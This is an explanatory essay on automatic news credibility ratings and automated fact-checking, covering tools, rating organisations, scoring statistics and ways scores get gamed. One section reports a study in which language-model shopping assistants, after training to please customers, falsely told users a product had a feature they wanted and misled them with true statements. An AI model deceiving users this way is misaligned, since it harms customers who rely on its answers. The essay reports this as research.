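# Automatic credibility ratings for news: how "bullshit ratings" work, and what automated fact-checking can and cannot do

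## What an automatic media rating is and who has proposed one

An automatic media rating is a number or grade that software assigns to a piece of news, or to the people and publications behind it, to estimate their reliability. Proposals for such ratings multiplied after 2016, when the Brexit vote and the US presidential election made the phrase "fake news" widely known. Some have the word "bullshit", or its initials, in their names. Their makers mostly use the word to mean "false", but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used it to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true, which can therefore be true by accident.

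### What gets a rating, and who judges it

In *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021) sort the research by what it assesses: claims, articles, authors (users, on social media) or outlets. A claim is a single statement that somebody could check against evidence, such as "the council cut the library budget by a third". An article usually contains many claims, mixed with opinion and prediction that nobody can check. An author's record covers many articles, and the record of an outlet, meaning a whole publication or news site, covers many authors.

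Ratings of larger units, such as whole outlets, are faster to produce but less informative. Nakov and colleagues favour rating outlets because checkers cannot keep up with every suspicious claim and because evidence takes time to accumulate. For some very viral claims, more than half of the sharing happens in the first ten minutes. They reason that outlets that have published false material before are more likely to do it again, so a program can flag a new article as soon as it appears by looking up its publisher. That flag is based on the outlet's past, which may not fit the new article.

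A rating can come from experts, crowds or machines. The experts are journalists and editors who apply written criteria. The crowds are readers, trained or untrained, whose votes are combined by a formula. The machines are programs that apply fixed rules or, more recently, language models, which are AI systems that read and produce text. The three overlap a good deal because researchers often train machines on experts' labels.

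### How a program gets from an article to a score

Automated fact-checking is software that finds claims, gathers evidence and labels each claim with a verdict, such as "true", "mostly false" or "not enough information", with little or no human help. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes the standard procedure as picking out the claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification for it. The checker in *VEX-Bench* (2026) splits an article into 10 to 20 small claims, looks for web evidence on each, and returns verdicts and scores. It softens a negative verdict if it has found nothing that refutes the claim. Rating an outlet also requires combining the results for its articles. The system in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) compares each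 article with Google search results and labels it true, mixed or false. It weights the labels by publication date and feeds them, with the output of three other language-model modules, into a decision tree (a chain of simple rules) that produces the outlet's rating.

*Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from software, cites a content analysis which found that only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence. Without evidence, a program has to judge a claim by its wording and context.

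Some raters do that on purpose. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers and describes a method that first detects "credibility signals", such as bias, persuasion techniques or logical fallacies, and then combines them into one credibility score. The signals can include claim checks but don't have to. The survey also notes that researchers share no single definition of credibility and no standard scale for it, so a 70 from one program may not be comparable to a 70 from another.

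### From a browser add-on to language models

The web designer Daniel Sieradski released the best-known early product, B.S. Detector, in November 2016. This browser add-on scanned a page for links, compared them with a list of suspect domains and put a warning next to any match, without analyzing the articles' text. Sieradski said it took an hour to make, according to Quartz's *Facebook warned people that a popular fake news detector might be "unsafe"*, and people installed it about 25,000 times in two weeks. It sorts sites into ten categories, including fake news, satire, "junk science", clickbait and "extreme bias", according to *B.S. Detector*, the Firefox add-on store listing by Sieradski's company, The Self Agency.

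The warnings therefore depended entirely on the list, and one wrong entry could put a warning on every link to a site. IBTimes UK's *Facebook briefly blocked fake news detecting plug-in BS Detector* (2016) quotes Sieradski as conceding that "this isn't the best methodology". He later replaced the home-made list with one from OpenSources, a separate project that classified news sites. Before that, Naked Capitalism (2016), a finance and politics blog on the original list, reported that Sieradski had admitted the blog and several other sites should never have been there, but had then put out another release with the error still in it. The blog is an interested party, and its lawyer had already written to Sieradski.

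In May 2018, during a run of bad press for Tesla, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he would create a site where the public could "rate the core truth of any article" and see a credibility score over time for each journalist, editor and publication. He thought of calling it Pravda, Russian for "truth". In *Elon Musk reveals plan for media ratings website with 'credibility score'*, Tobitt (2018) reported that 88% of 576,414 votes in Musk's own Twitter poll favoured the idea. The site never launched under that name, but the research group Forethought has since proposed a related idea called reliability tracking.

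The journalism institute Poynter (2018) published a reply by a fact-checker who had once run a crowdsourced checking site, much of which still applies. The writer argued that people with the most followers can mobilise voters against accurate but unwelcome reporting. Musk had already used an account with 21.8 million followers to goad the media into getting their own supporters to vote. An article with dozens of claims also has no obvious single score. Credibility varies by subject too, and the writer was an excellent source on fact-checking but a terrible one on American football. The writer had received at least four pitches in a few months for AI that would rate the entire internet.

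Kim and Ranganathan (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Credibility*, had already described a more careful crowd design. PublicEditor, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, would train volunteers to recognise more than 150 "credibility concepts", from argumentative fallacies to journalistic practices. The volunteers would judge how an article reached its claims and mostly leave aside whether the claims were true. Suppose an article reports that Advil cures cancer. One volunteer tags the passage as a possible confusion of correlation with causation, and a second, trained in that concept, sees only the passage and decides whether the tag is right. A formula then gives more weight to volunteers whose answers tend to match those of experts, and discards questions on which the answers split into two camps. (Community Notes, the crowd system on Musk's platform X, also takes disagreement into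 account, but it looks for notes that people on both sides find helpful.) The results are used to score articles, journalists and sites.

The Factual, which launched in 2019, automated a similar choice. Its software graded more than 10,000 articles a day on the site's history, the author's expertise, the article's tone and the quality of its sources, and took a weighted average, according to Axios' *Yahoo buys The Factual to add news credibility ratings* (2022). In *How it works*, a guide for members of a Reddit news forum, the company said it "can never say if an article is true or false", only that the article has the attributes of a highly credible one.

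A longer guide from The Factual explains how a Washington Post weather story scored 73%. The author had written a lot about meteorology, which raised the score, but the software counted one link and four quotations and rated the sourcing as medium. The guide also lists known problems: articles from Reuters and The Economist often had no byline, which lowered their scores, and outlets that choose not to link to outside sources also lost marks. The company interpreted its percentage as the probability that an article is informative. This seems generous, because the company says it had not trained the model on articles already classed as good or bad. The 73% is a weighted average on a 100-point scale, with no record of how often such scores were right.

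Recent add-ons rely entirely on a language model to produce the rating. *BS Detector*, a 2026 Chrome add-on unrelated to Sieradski's, searches the web and databases of published fact-checks, then scores text, images or audio from 0 ("Truthful") to 100 ("Total BS"). Its makers say it is "not a definitive fact-checker". Truespire Systems' *PRUUF Score* grades an article out of 100 on eight criteria. The company does not rate outlets because, it says, a respected outlet can run a sloppy piece. One of the eight criteria is the author's intent, which is closer to Frankfurt's meaning than anything in the other add-on. Few people use these add-ons. Their store pages showed three users and one user respectively in 2026, and the Firefox version of the original B.S. Detector was down to 126. Neither new add-on's store page gives test results.

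### Three human yardsticks

Researchers test automatic ratings by comparing them with ratings made by people, and they repeatedly use those from three organisations.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates individual claims on a six-step "Truth-O-Meter": True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False (at first "Barely True"), False and Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both false and ridiculous. In *Behind the Meter*, Adair (2007) defended the middle steps by saying that in politics "truth is not black and white", since a statement can be accurate but leave out something important. PolitiFact says that today a writer researches the claim and recommends a ruling, and a panel of at least three editors decides.

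NewsGuard rates outlets. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz started the company in 2018, and its analysts mark each news site on nine pass-or-fail criteria, with these points under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* as of April 2026:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
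| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 |
| Names of those in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names of writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets all of a criterion's points or none. NewsGuard accepts that this can make scores less precise, but argues that partial credit is not feasible when people rate thousands of sites. An outlet that failed the two most heavily weighted criteria and passed the other seven would score 60, which NewsGuard describes as "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard gave sites a green mark for 60 or above and a red mark for anything lower until it began displaying the score itself, a change it explained in its *Note to Users*.

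Brill and Crovitz explained why they rate sites in a 2018 interview with ProMarket, a blog at the University of Chicago. Brill thought it far more feasible than checking articles one by one: "You're covering a lot more ground in a lot more reasonable context." He also acknowledged that a site rating would not have caught Judith Miller, the New York Times reporter, writing that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The Times was rated green, so a reader who relied on the icon would have had no warning about some of the most consequential wrong stories of the period. The founders also distrusted machines. Crovitz said that the Denver Guardian, a site set up to spread a made-up story about a murdered FBI agent, looked just like the real Denver Post to a machine, though he was judging the software of 2018.

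Media Bias/Fact Check also rates outlets, and tests of automated rating systems very often use its labels. Its *Methodology* describes a factual score from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) that combines failed fact-checks over the past five years (weighted 40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). In the site's worked example, an outlet scores 4, 6, 7 and 6 on these, which gives 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, or "Mixed". Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, which is a thin sample for a large newspaper. People make all the ratings, and the site allows AI only for copyediting.

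Media Bias/Fact Check also gives each outlet a separate credibility grade, which combines points for factual reporting with points for political centrism, web traffic and age. Researchers who use this grade also adopt those scoring choices. The site's *About This Data* page lists 6,000 outlets as high credibility, 1,477 as medium and 3,160 as low.

### How researchers score a machine

The reference verdict is the human judgement used in a test to decide whether the machine was right. A machine that matches PolitiFact's verdicts perfectly also repeats PolitiFact's errors.

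Suppose a program reads 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The base rate, the share of all claims that are false, is 10%. The program flags 150 claims, and 75 of those are false. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 75 out of 150, or 50%. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 75 out of 100, or 75%. Either figure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a program that flags every claim has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%.

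F1 combines the two into one figure between 0 and 1 that is nearer the lower of them. Here it is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 ÷ (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for every verdict category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The program left 850 claims unflagged, of which 825 were true, giving it an F1 of 0.94 on true claims and a macro F1 of 0.77. A program that called every claim true would have a macro F1 of only 0.47, even though both programs give the right verdict on 900 of the 1,000 claims, an accuracy of 90%.

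For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose experts give four outlets 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, and a machine gives them 60, 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is 1. If the machine swapped its scores for the two lowest-rated outlets, the correlation would drop to 0.8. Even with a correlation of 1, the scores themselves can differ widely. The machine gave 60 points to an outlet that the experts gave 20, which on NewsGuard's scale would move the outlet from "Proceed with Maximum Caution" to "Credible with Exceptions".

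## What a single score can and cannot measure

A reader who sees a score of 60 out of 100 can't tell what is wrong with the article. It may contain false claims, true but misleading claims, unsupported claims, or claims whose author didn't care whether they were true. Checkers need different evidence for each fault, and the text may show no sign of an author's indifference to the truth.

### False, misleading, unsupported and bullshit

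Suppose a town council cuts its library budget by a third and gives the same sum to a charity that now runs two of the branches. A newspaper that says the council halved the budget has made a false claim. A newspaper that reports the cut accurately but leaves out the charity has misled its readers. If a newspaper adds, without a source, that 40 librarians will lose their jobs, that claim is unsupported, though it may turn out to be right. A columnist who dislikes the council might write that it cut the budget "by a third" because that sounds about right, without looking at the accounts. That sentence is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even though the figure is correct. The same sentence would not be bullshit if it came from a reporter who had read the accounts.

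Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* begins with the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug as deceptive misrepresentation "short of lying". If humbug requires an intention to deceive, it depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, so it can't be a property of the statement alone. The same is true of lying. Bullshit, on Frankfurt's account, doesn't even require the speaker to have a view about what is true. His example is a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein visiting Fania Pascal after she had her tonsils out. When she said she felt like a dog that had been run over, he answered in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Her fault, as Frankfurt imagines Wittgenstein seeing it, was that "she is not even trying" to describe things accurately. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake.

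Bullshit can be carefully crafted. Frankfurt finds some of the purest cases in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use polling and market research to get every word right. A program that looks for careless writing would miss their work. Reitsma (2025) notes in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* that Frankfurt also thought bullshit was a "greater enemy of the truth" than lying.

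In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Frankfurt had described only one kind of bullshit. Cohen pointed to another kind, nonsense, which depends on the text itself, whatever the writer was thinking. A program could in principle look for nonsense. But Cohen thought this kind mattered most in academic writing, and it seems less useful for rating news, where a bad article is usually easy to understand.

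### Measuring indifference to the truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number for language models, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ s × √(q(1 − q))

For each statement, the researchers record the model's probability that the statement is true (the "belief") and the label, true or false, that the model then gives the user. In the formula, m₁ is the average belief for statements labeled true, m₀ is the average for those labeled false, s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements labeled true. The result, r, is the correlation between the beliefs and the labels.

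For example, a speaker might give four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. An honest speaker calls the first two true and the others false, so m₁ is 0.85, m₀ is 0.15, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. A consistent liar does the reverse, so r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. If a speaker instead calls the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 true and the other two false, m₁ and m₀ are both 0.5, r is zero and the index is 1.

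The index separates indifference from lying, as Frankfurt wanted, but it doesn't measure truthfulness. A sincere speaker whose beliefs are all wrong also scores 0.01. The index is undefined for a speaker who calls every statement true, because m₀ doesn't exist, even though it's hard to think of a clearer example of indifference.

To estimate the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues presented each statement as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model gave to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. Whether that probability counts as a belief is debatable, but researchers can measure it. No one can measure a columnist's beliefs this way, so a rating program has only the columnist's published assertions to work from.

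In an experiment in the same paper, small Llama models acted as shopping assistants. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, told it that the product didn't, or gave it no information. They compared the models before and after training on human feedback, which rewarded pleasing the customer on the spot. With no information, one model told customers that the feature was there 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. A customer who saw only the answers could not have told which had happened. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the problem of telling indifference from ignorance still applies to them and to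 people.

The paper also tries to label four kinds of bullshit from the text: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. People barely agreed on these labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But after the training, paltering lowered the value of shoppers' decisions by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. A rating that counts only false claims would miss paltering, the most harmful of the four.

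### The dispute over fact-checking

Restricting a rating to true and false doesn't remove judgement calls. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous when they often aren't, and so mistake real disagreements for lies. They were criticising human checkers, but anyone who designs an automatic rating faces the same judgement calls.

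A score can mislead because it depends on which statements the checker chooses. Suppose a senator makes 1,000 factual statements in a year and 50 are false. A checker picks 40 that look suspicious and finds that 25 are false. Even if the checker judged all 40 correctly, the published record shows the senator being wrong 62.5% of the time, when the real figure is 5%.

Checkers also have to decide what counts as one claim. The sentence "The council cut the library budget by a third, closed two branches and drove down children's reading scores" is false as a single claim if any part of it is false. A checker who splits it into three claims might find two that are true and one that is hard to settle. Uscinski and Butler objected to checkers who lump several facts together, but splitting them also affects scores. If an article has five sentences with three facts in each, and one fact is wrong,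 its error rate is 20% counting by sentence and about 7% counting by fact.

Some statements are also ambiguous. PolitiFact gave a False rating to Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and a Half True rating to Joe Biden's statement that vaccinated people "cannot spread" the coronavirus. Both statements rule out every exception if read strictly, but mean "hardly any" if read loosely. A critic can fairly ask why Trump's statement got the strict reading, and a defender can answer that the word "whatsoever" justifies it. I doubt any rule for reading such sentences would satisfy both.

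Causal claims are harder still to check. Whether the cuts drove down reading scores depends on what the scores would have been without them, and no document records that. Predictions can't be checked until the outcome is known, so a checker who rates one earlier is rating its plausibility. Even afterwards, one outcome can't show that a forecast of "70% likely" was wrong.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had made the mistake they criticised. They took examples from several organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, then generalised to all fact-checking without counting how common the problems were. Amazeen presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking has a role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

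Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement among checkers doesn't show they are accurate, because checkers who share a political bias would agree too. He also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about causes or the future.

He is right that agreement can't prove accuracy, but the claim that checkers share a bias also needs evidence, and it poorly explains why two checkers agree on the size of a budget. Amazeen's point about unambiguous deception also still stands, since the critique doesn't show that plain falsehoods are rare or hard to identify. I think the objection about selection is the easiest for software to meet, because a program can check every claim in an article, or a random sample, which no newsroom has the resources to do. It can also split sentences by one fixed rule, which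 makes the results consistent, if still somewhat arbitrary. But checking claims faster doesn't make ambiguous or causal ones easier to judge.

### Misleading with true statements

How much we can learn from counting false claims depends on how outlets mislead people. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a liberal who distrusts Fox News should still believe it if it reports a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium with live footage. He reasons that Fox slants its coverage but doesn't invent shootings, because slanting brings only more complaints from the usual critics, while inventing a shooting would cause a giant scandal. A viewer who knows which kinds of deception an outlet avoids can learn a lot from it, even with good reason to distrust it.

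Alexander's example from the other political side is a Washington Post article about Abraham Lincoln's supposed friendship with Karl Marx. The article mentions that Marx sent letters to Lincoln, but not that presidents get thousands of letters or that there is no evidence Lincoln read Marx's. He finds that the article, apart from its headline and subtitle, mostly sticks to literally true statements, yet a trusting reader would come away believing something false.

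In a follow-up, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, Alexander extends the argument from the New York Times to Infowars, the conspiracy site run by Alex Jones. Infowars published an article headed "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook", about the school shooting in Connecticut. The FBI's crime statistics listed no murders in the town that year because they relied on reports from local police, and the state police had handled the case. Similarly, Fox accurately reported that Senator Rand Paul had claimed there was statistical fraud in the 2020 election.

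Reported speech like this is a serious problem for a rating program. If the program checks whether Paul said it, Fox gets credit for a true claim. If it checks whether there was fraud, every outlet that quotes Paul to refute him loses marks, unless the program also works out what conclusion the article leads readers to. Alexander thinks such decisions can't be made mechanical. "You will always need to make judgment calls" about which true facts matter, he writes, and people who want to ban misinformation can't avoid those calls by banning only false statements.

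The evidence is a set of anecdotes. Alexander took some articles from readers who were trying to prove him wrong, which is a fairly tough test, but found others by searching and picking an early result. He never estimates what share of misleading articles contain a false claim. He is also lenient about what counts as lying. He concedes that one Infowars article included a fake history of the Illuminati but excuses it because Infowars didn't invent it. A reader had also pointed out that a court ordered Jones to pay $965 million for defamation over claims that the shooting was a hoax and the grieving parents were actors. Those claims were false, even if the article about the FBI's figures wasn't, so a rating program would catch some of Infowars's falsehoods. I still find the general claim plausible for large outlets, which have more to lose.

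An accurate average can still be a bad guide to the claims that readers worry about. Suppose 95% of an outlet's claims are routine (who won, what the police said, when the meeting starts) and 1% of those are wrong. The other 5% concern matters on which the outlet has an agenda, and 40% of those are wrong. Just under 3% of its claims are wrong, so it scores 97 out of 100. A reader who applies that score to a political scoop on which the outlet has an agenda will be badly overconfident.

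Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Bounded Distrust*, accepts the core idea but thinks the skill is harder than Alexander suggests. Readers have to work out an outlet's unwritten rules and incentives, and the task is often "anti-inductive", meaning a pattern tends to stop working once people have learned to use it. A program trained on last year's articles will therefore probably be less reliable on new ones.

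### Why most flags can be wrong

Now set these problems aside and suppose that every article is plainly true or plainly false. Scoring still runs into arithmetic.

Take a detector that catches 90% of false articles and clears 95% of true ones, and run it on 10,000 articles, of which 2% are false. It catches 180 of the 200 false articles. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 true ones, which is 490. That makes 670 flags, and only 180 of them, or 27%, are on false articles. The same detector looks very different when false articles are more common:

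| Share of articles that are false | False articles flagged | True articles flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A company could test this detector on a collection in which half the articles are false, report a precision of 95%, and then release it to readers of ordinary news, where nearly three in four of its warnings would be wrong. To reach a precision of 80% when 2% of articles are false, the detector could raise only 45 false alarms, so it would have to clear 99.5% of true articles instead of 95%.

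The absence of a flag is more informative. At the 2% base rate, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged articles (about 0.2%) are false. So the detector could help decide what a human should look at first, even though printing its flags as warnings would be unfair.

### Which errors count most

Suppose outlet A makes 2 grave errors in 100 claims, such as naming an innocent man as a murderer, and outlet B makes 10 trivial errors in 100 claims, such as misspelling a street name. If every error counts equally, A scores better, with an error rate of 2% against B's 10%. If a grave error counts ten times as much as a trivial one, B scores better, with 10 penalty points against A's 20.

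The order changes at a weight of 5. Whether the right weight is above or below that depends on what the reader cares about, so no amount of checking can settle it. Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard made similar choices when they set their weights, but they publish the weights, so a reader can at least disagree. When a product simply asks a language model for a number out of 100, readers can't see the weights, and the people who built the product may not be able to either.

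A designer can show how much a ranking depends on the weights by computing it under several sets of them. If A beats C under every reasonable set, their order reflects a difference between A and C, but if A and B keep swapping places, their order mostly reflects the choice of weights.

### How many claims a comparison takes

Even with agreed weights and a perfect checker, a rating rests on a sample. Say outlet D gets 5% of its claims wrong and outlet E gets 7% wrong. The standard formula for the number of claims to check from each is:

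n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good outlets. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power" of the comparison) of detecting the difference if it exists. The rest of the formula compares the random variation in the two error rates with the gap between them.

If 100 claims were checked from each outlet, the worse one would get the better score more than one time in five. If the checker found 5 errors in 100 claims, the true error rate could reasonably be anything from about 2% to 11%.

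A sample of 2,200 claims is about 150 articles if each contains 15 claims, which is in the middle of the range for the checker in VEX-Bench. A newspaper can easily supply that many, but a journalist who publishes two articles a week would need almost a year and a half. Separate ratings for that journalist's work on crime and on economics would each need 2,200 claims. The formula also treats claims as independent, but one bad source can make half the claims in an article false. If claims in the same article have even a modest correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises to about 5,300 claims.

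Big differences take far fewer claims to detect. Under the same assumptions, telling an error rate of 5% from one of 20% takes only about 75 claims from each outlet. So a modest sample can separate a careful newspaper from a very careless one, but it can't rank the careful newspapers, though readers may be tempted to rank them when scores run from 0 to 100.

### Correcting for the checker's own errors

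A real checker makes mistakes, and if their rates are known, a statistician can correct for them. Let p be the share of an outlet's claims that are false, and use the same detector as before, this time on claims. It flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones:

share flagged = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives:

p = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ 0.85

If 2% of an outlet's claims are false, the detector flags 6.7% of all its claims. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.067 and dividing by 0.85 gives the original 0.02. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It recovers the overall share of false claims even though most of the individual flags are wrong.

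The corrected score is less precise because false alarms add noise. Even if the detector's error rates are known exactly, telling outlet D from outlet E takes about 4,900 claims from each instead of 2,200.

A worse problem arises when the detector's error rates differ between outlets. Suppose another outlet also gets 2% of its claims wrong, but covers small-town politics, where there is little evidence online. The detector clears only 90% of its true claims. It therefore flags 11.6% of the outlet's claims, and the formula, which still assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%, converts this to an error rate of 7.8%. The outlet looks almost four times as inaccurate as an equally accurate competitor. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

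The same would happen if the checker were harsher on conservative outlets than on liberal ones, or the other way round. Good average performance doesn't rule this out. To correct for it, people can check a sample from each outlet and topic and estimate the error rates separately. But estimating a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 true claims, and checking that many is nearly the same as rating the outlet by hand. Pooling similar outlets would reduce the work, but it assumes that the checker has the same error rates for all of them. And if people make the same mistakes as the checker, their sample won't reveal the problem.

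### The case for tracking reliability anyway

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (December 2025) makes the best argument for scoring that I know of. It starts by observing that people gain more from sounding confident than from being accurate. Pundits whose bold predictions turn out wrong just make new ones, politicians make promises they expect voters to forget, and chief executives oversell their technology. "Reliability tracking" would make their records easy to see.

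The proposed browser widget would rate public figures and organisations. It would collect their past public statements, draw a sample of claims, date each one and sort them into types such as factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person or organisation did and when. The widget would show a separate rating for each type, and could also show that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. Users could inspect the individual evaluations and adjust the method.

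This design avoids several of the difficulties above. It samples statements instead of waiting for suspicious ones, leaves predictions until the outcome is known, and doesn't force everything into one number. It also makes sense as a way to change incentives. Forethought contrasts a high-honesty equilibrium, in which people notice and punish lies, so that honesty is usually the best policy, with a low-honesty equilibrium, in which lying is unremarkable and often benefits the liar. It expects most of the benefit to come from moving society towards the high-honesty equilibrium, more than from helping readers judge individual articles. Even a score too noisy to distinguish 5% from 7% can help with this, because a politician who expects each falsehood to lower the score on average has a reason to tell fewer.

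Money is probably not the main obstacle. Forethought estimates that evaluating one claim takes thousands of tokens, that a meaningful record needs hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, and that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. This roughly agrees with the sampling arithmetic. At 3,000 tokens a claim, and the one to ten cents per 1,000 tokens that Forethought assumes in another sketch, 2,200 claims would cost between $66 and $660. Although that is too much for one curious reader to spend, it is very little for a rating that thousands of people use.

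Forethought offers its answers to the conceptual problems as best guesses, and they vary in quality. For vague claims, it suggests a weighted average across the plausible interpretations. If the strict reading of Biden's statement about vaccines is false and the loose one is true, equal weights give it half marks, which seems reasonable. But a speaker who learns this can choose words with one true reading and one false reading, count on the audience to hear the false one, and still get half marks every time. A better rule would set the weights by how the audience understands the words. Researchers could find that out with surveys, though different audiences will understand the same words differently, and surveys would add a good deal to the cost.

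Forethought suggests handling disputed facts by letting users specify the sources they trust, or by marking some claims as controversial. If users choose the sources, a conservative and a liberal may see different scores for the same senator, and each may see the one they expected. This respects disagreement, but it weakens the incentive to be honest, because a senator has little to fear from a bad score that only opponents see. Marking claims as controversial seems more promising to me, but people can make almost any fact controversial by disputing it loudly enough. If the tool then leaves such claims out, only routine material remains, and even slanted outlets are reliable on that if Alexander is right.

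To guard against lawsuits, Forethought suggests making the method highly transparent and stating clearly that the tool only reports what the method produces. It says this "probably helps". It also suggests transparency as a response to unreliable sources who attack the ratings or build rival tools that flatter them. Readers who can inspect an evaluation don't have to rely on the word of the person it criticises.

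Other sketches in the same document could deal with misleading truths better than a score does. "Rhetoric highlighting" would split a text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the works it cites, and underline passages that misquote them or insinuate something unsupported. "Provenance tracing" would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence, so a reader could see that the FBI's zero came from local police reports. Neither needs to reduce an outlet to a number, but both cost more per page. Forethought calculates that five model calls on each sentence would use 3 million tokens for an hour of reading and cost at least $1, perhaps hundreds of dollars. It also warns that errors could accumulate when models work on the output of other models.

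### Gaming the score

People who care about their scores will look for easy ways to raise them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Forethought worries that a tracker would encourage people to make boring statements and delete old ones that have aged badly. It proposes "counter-metrics" that record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

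Tracking deletions should work fairly well, provided the tool keeps its own archive and can distinguish an honest correction from a quiet removal. Otherwise it would punish the outlets that fix their mistakes. A measure of interest is shakier. Suppose an outlet with 10 errors in 100 claims starts publishing 100 correct football results. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, although its political coverage is as bad as ever. A counter-metric might discount the football, but then the outlet has a reason to find claims that the program considers interesting and that are still easy to get right. An outlet can also swap "the mayor is corrupt" for "critics call the mayor corrupt", or drop the false claim and arrange true ones to suggest it. The likely result of a score that counts false claims is more paltering. (Someone could also plant web pages for the checker to find, which is an attack on the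 evidence and not on the formula.)

Forethought's sketch of tests for AI systems suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time, so that nobody can aim at a fixed target. This might help here too, but it conflicts with the transparent method that is supposed to win trust and prevent lawsuits. A compromise would be to publish the rules but keep secret which claims the tool will sample. That would stop people from tidying up only the claims that will be checked, but publishing football results would still raise the score, whichever claims the tool sampled.

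Counter-metrics don't prevent another kind of gaming, in which someone builds up a good record and then uses it to spread one lie. For example, a commentator with 2,000 checked claims, all accurate, might invent a scandal about a candidate a week before an election. On a plain count, the commentator's score falls from 100 to 99.95. If the tool weighs this lie a hundred times as heavily as an ordinary error, the score falls to about 95, which is still good, and nobody sees the change until after the election. People are also more likely to believe the lie because they have watched the commentator be right 2,000 times.

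A commentator who has made 2,000 accurate claims may still lie to influence an election. Mowshowitz calls this "using the one time" and advises readers to be extra careful when the stakes are high enough for an outlet to consider it. A heavier penalty would help only if the commentator values future credibility more than the election result. A larger sample would not help either, because the 2,000 accurate claims were made when the commentator had very little to gain by lying. They are almost no evidence of what the commentator will do when there is a lot to gain.

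## How far human raters agree with one another

If two professional fact-checkers would disagree about a claim, a program's answer can count as wrong simply because the researchers used one checker's verdict as the reference rather than the other's.

### When two fact-checkers rate the same claim

Fact-checkers rarely check the same claims, which limits the evidence on how often they agree. In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios", rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. According to *FACTors* (2025), a study of the fact-checking industry, only 77 of the 1,503 fact-checks overlapped, and the two organisations agreed on 49 of those (64%). *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports that they agreed on obvious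 truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements. The overlap could not have been large, because only 325 of the fact-checks came from the Post, according to an appendix to the same paper.

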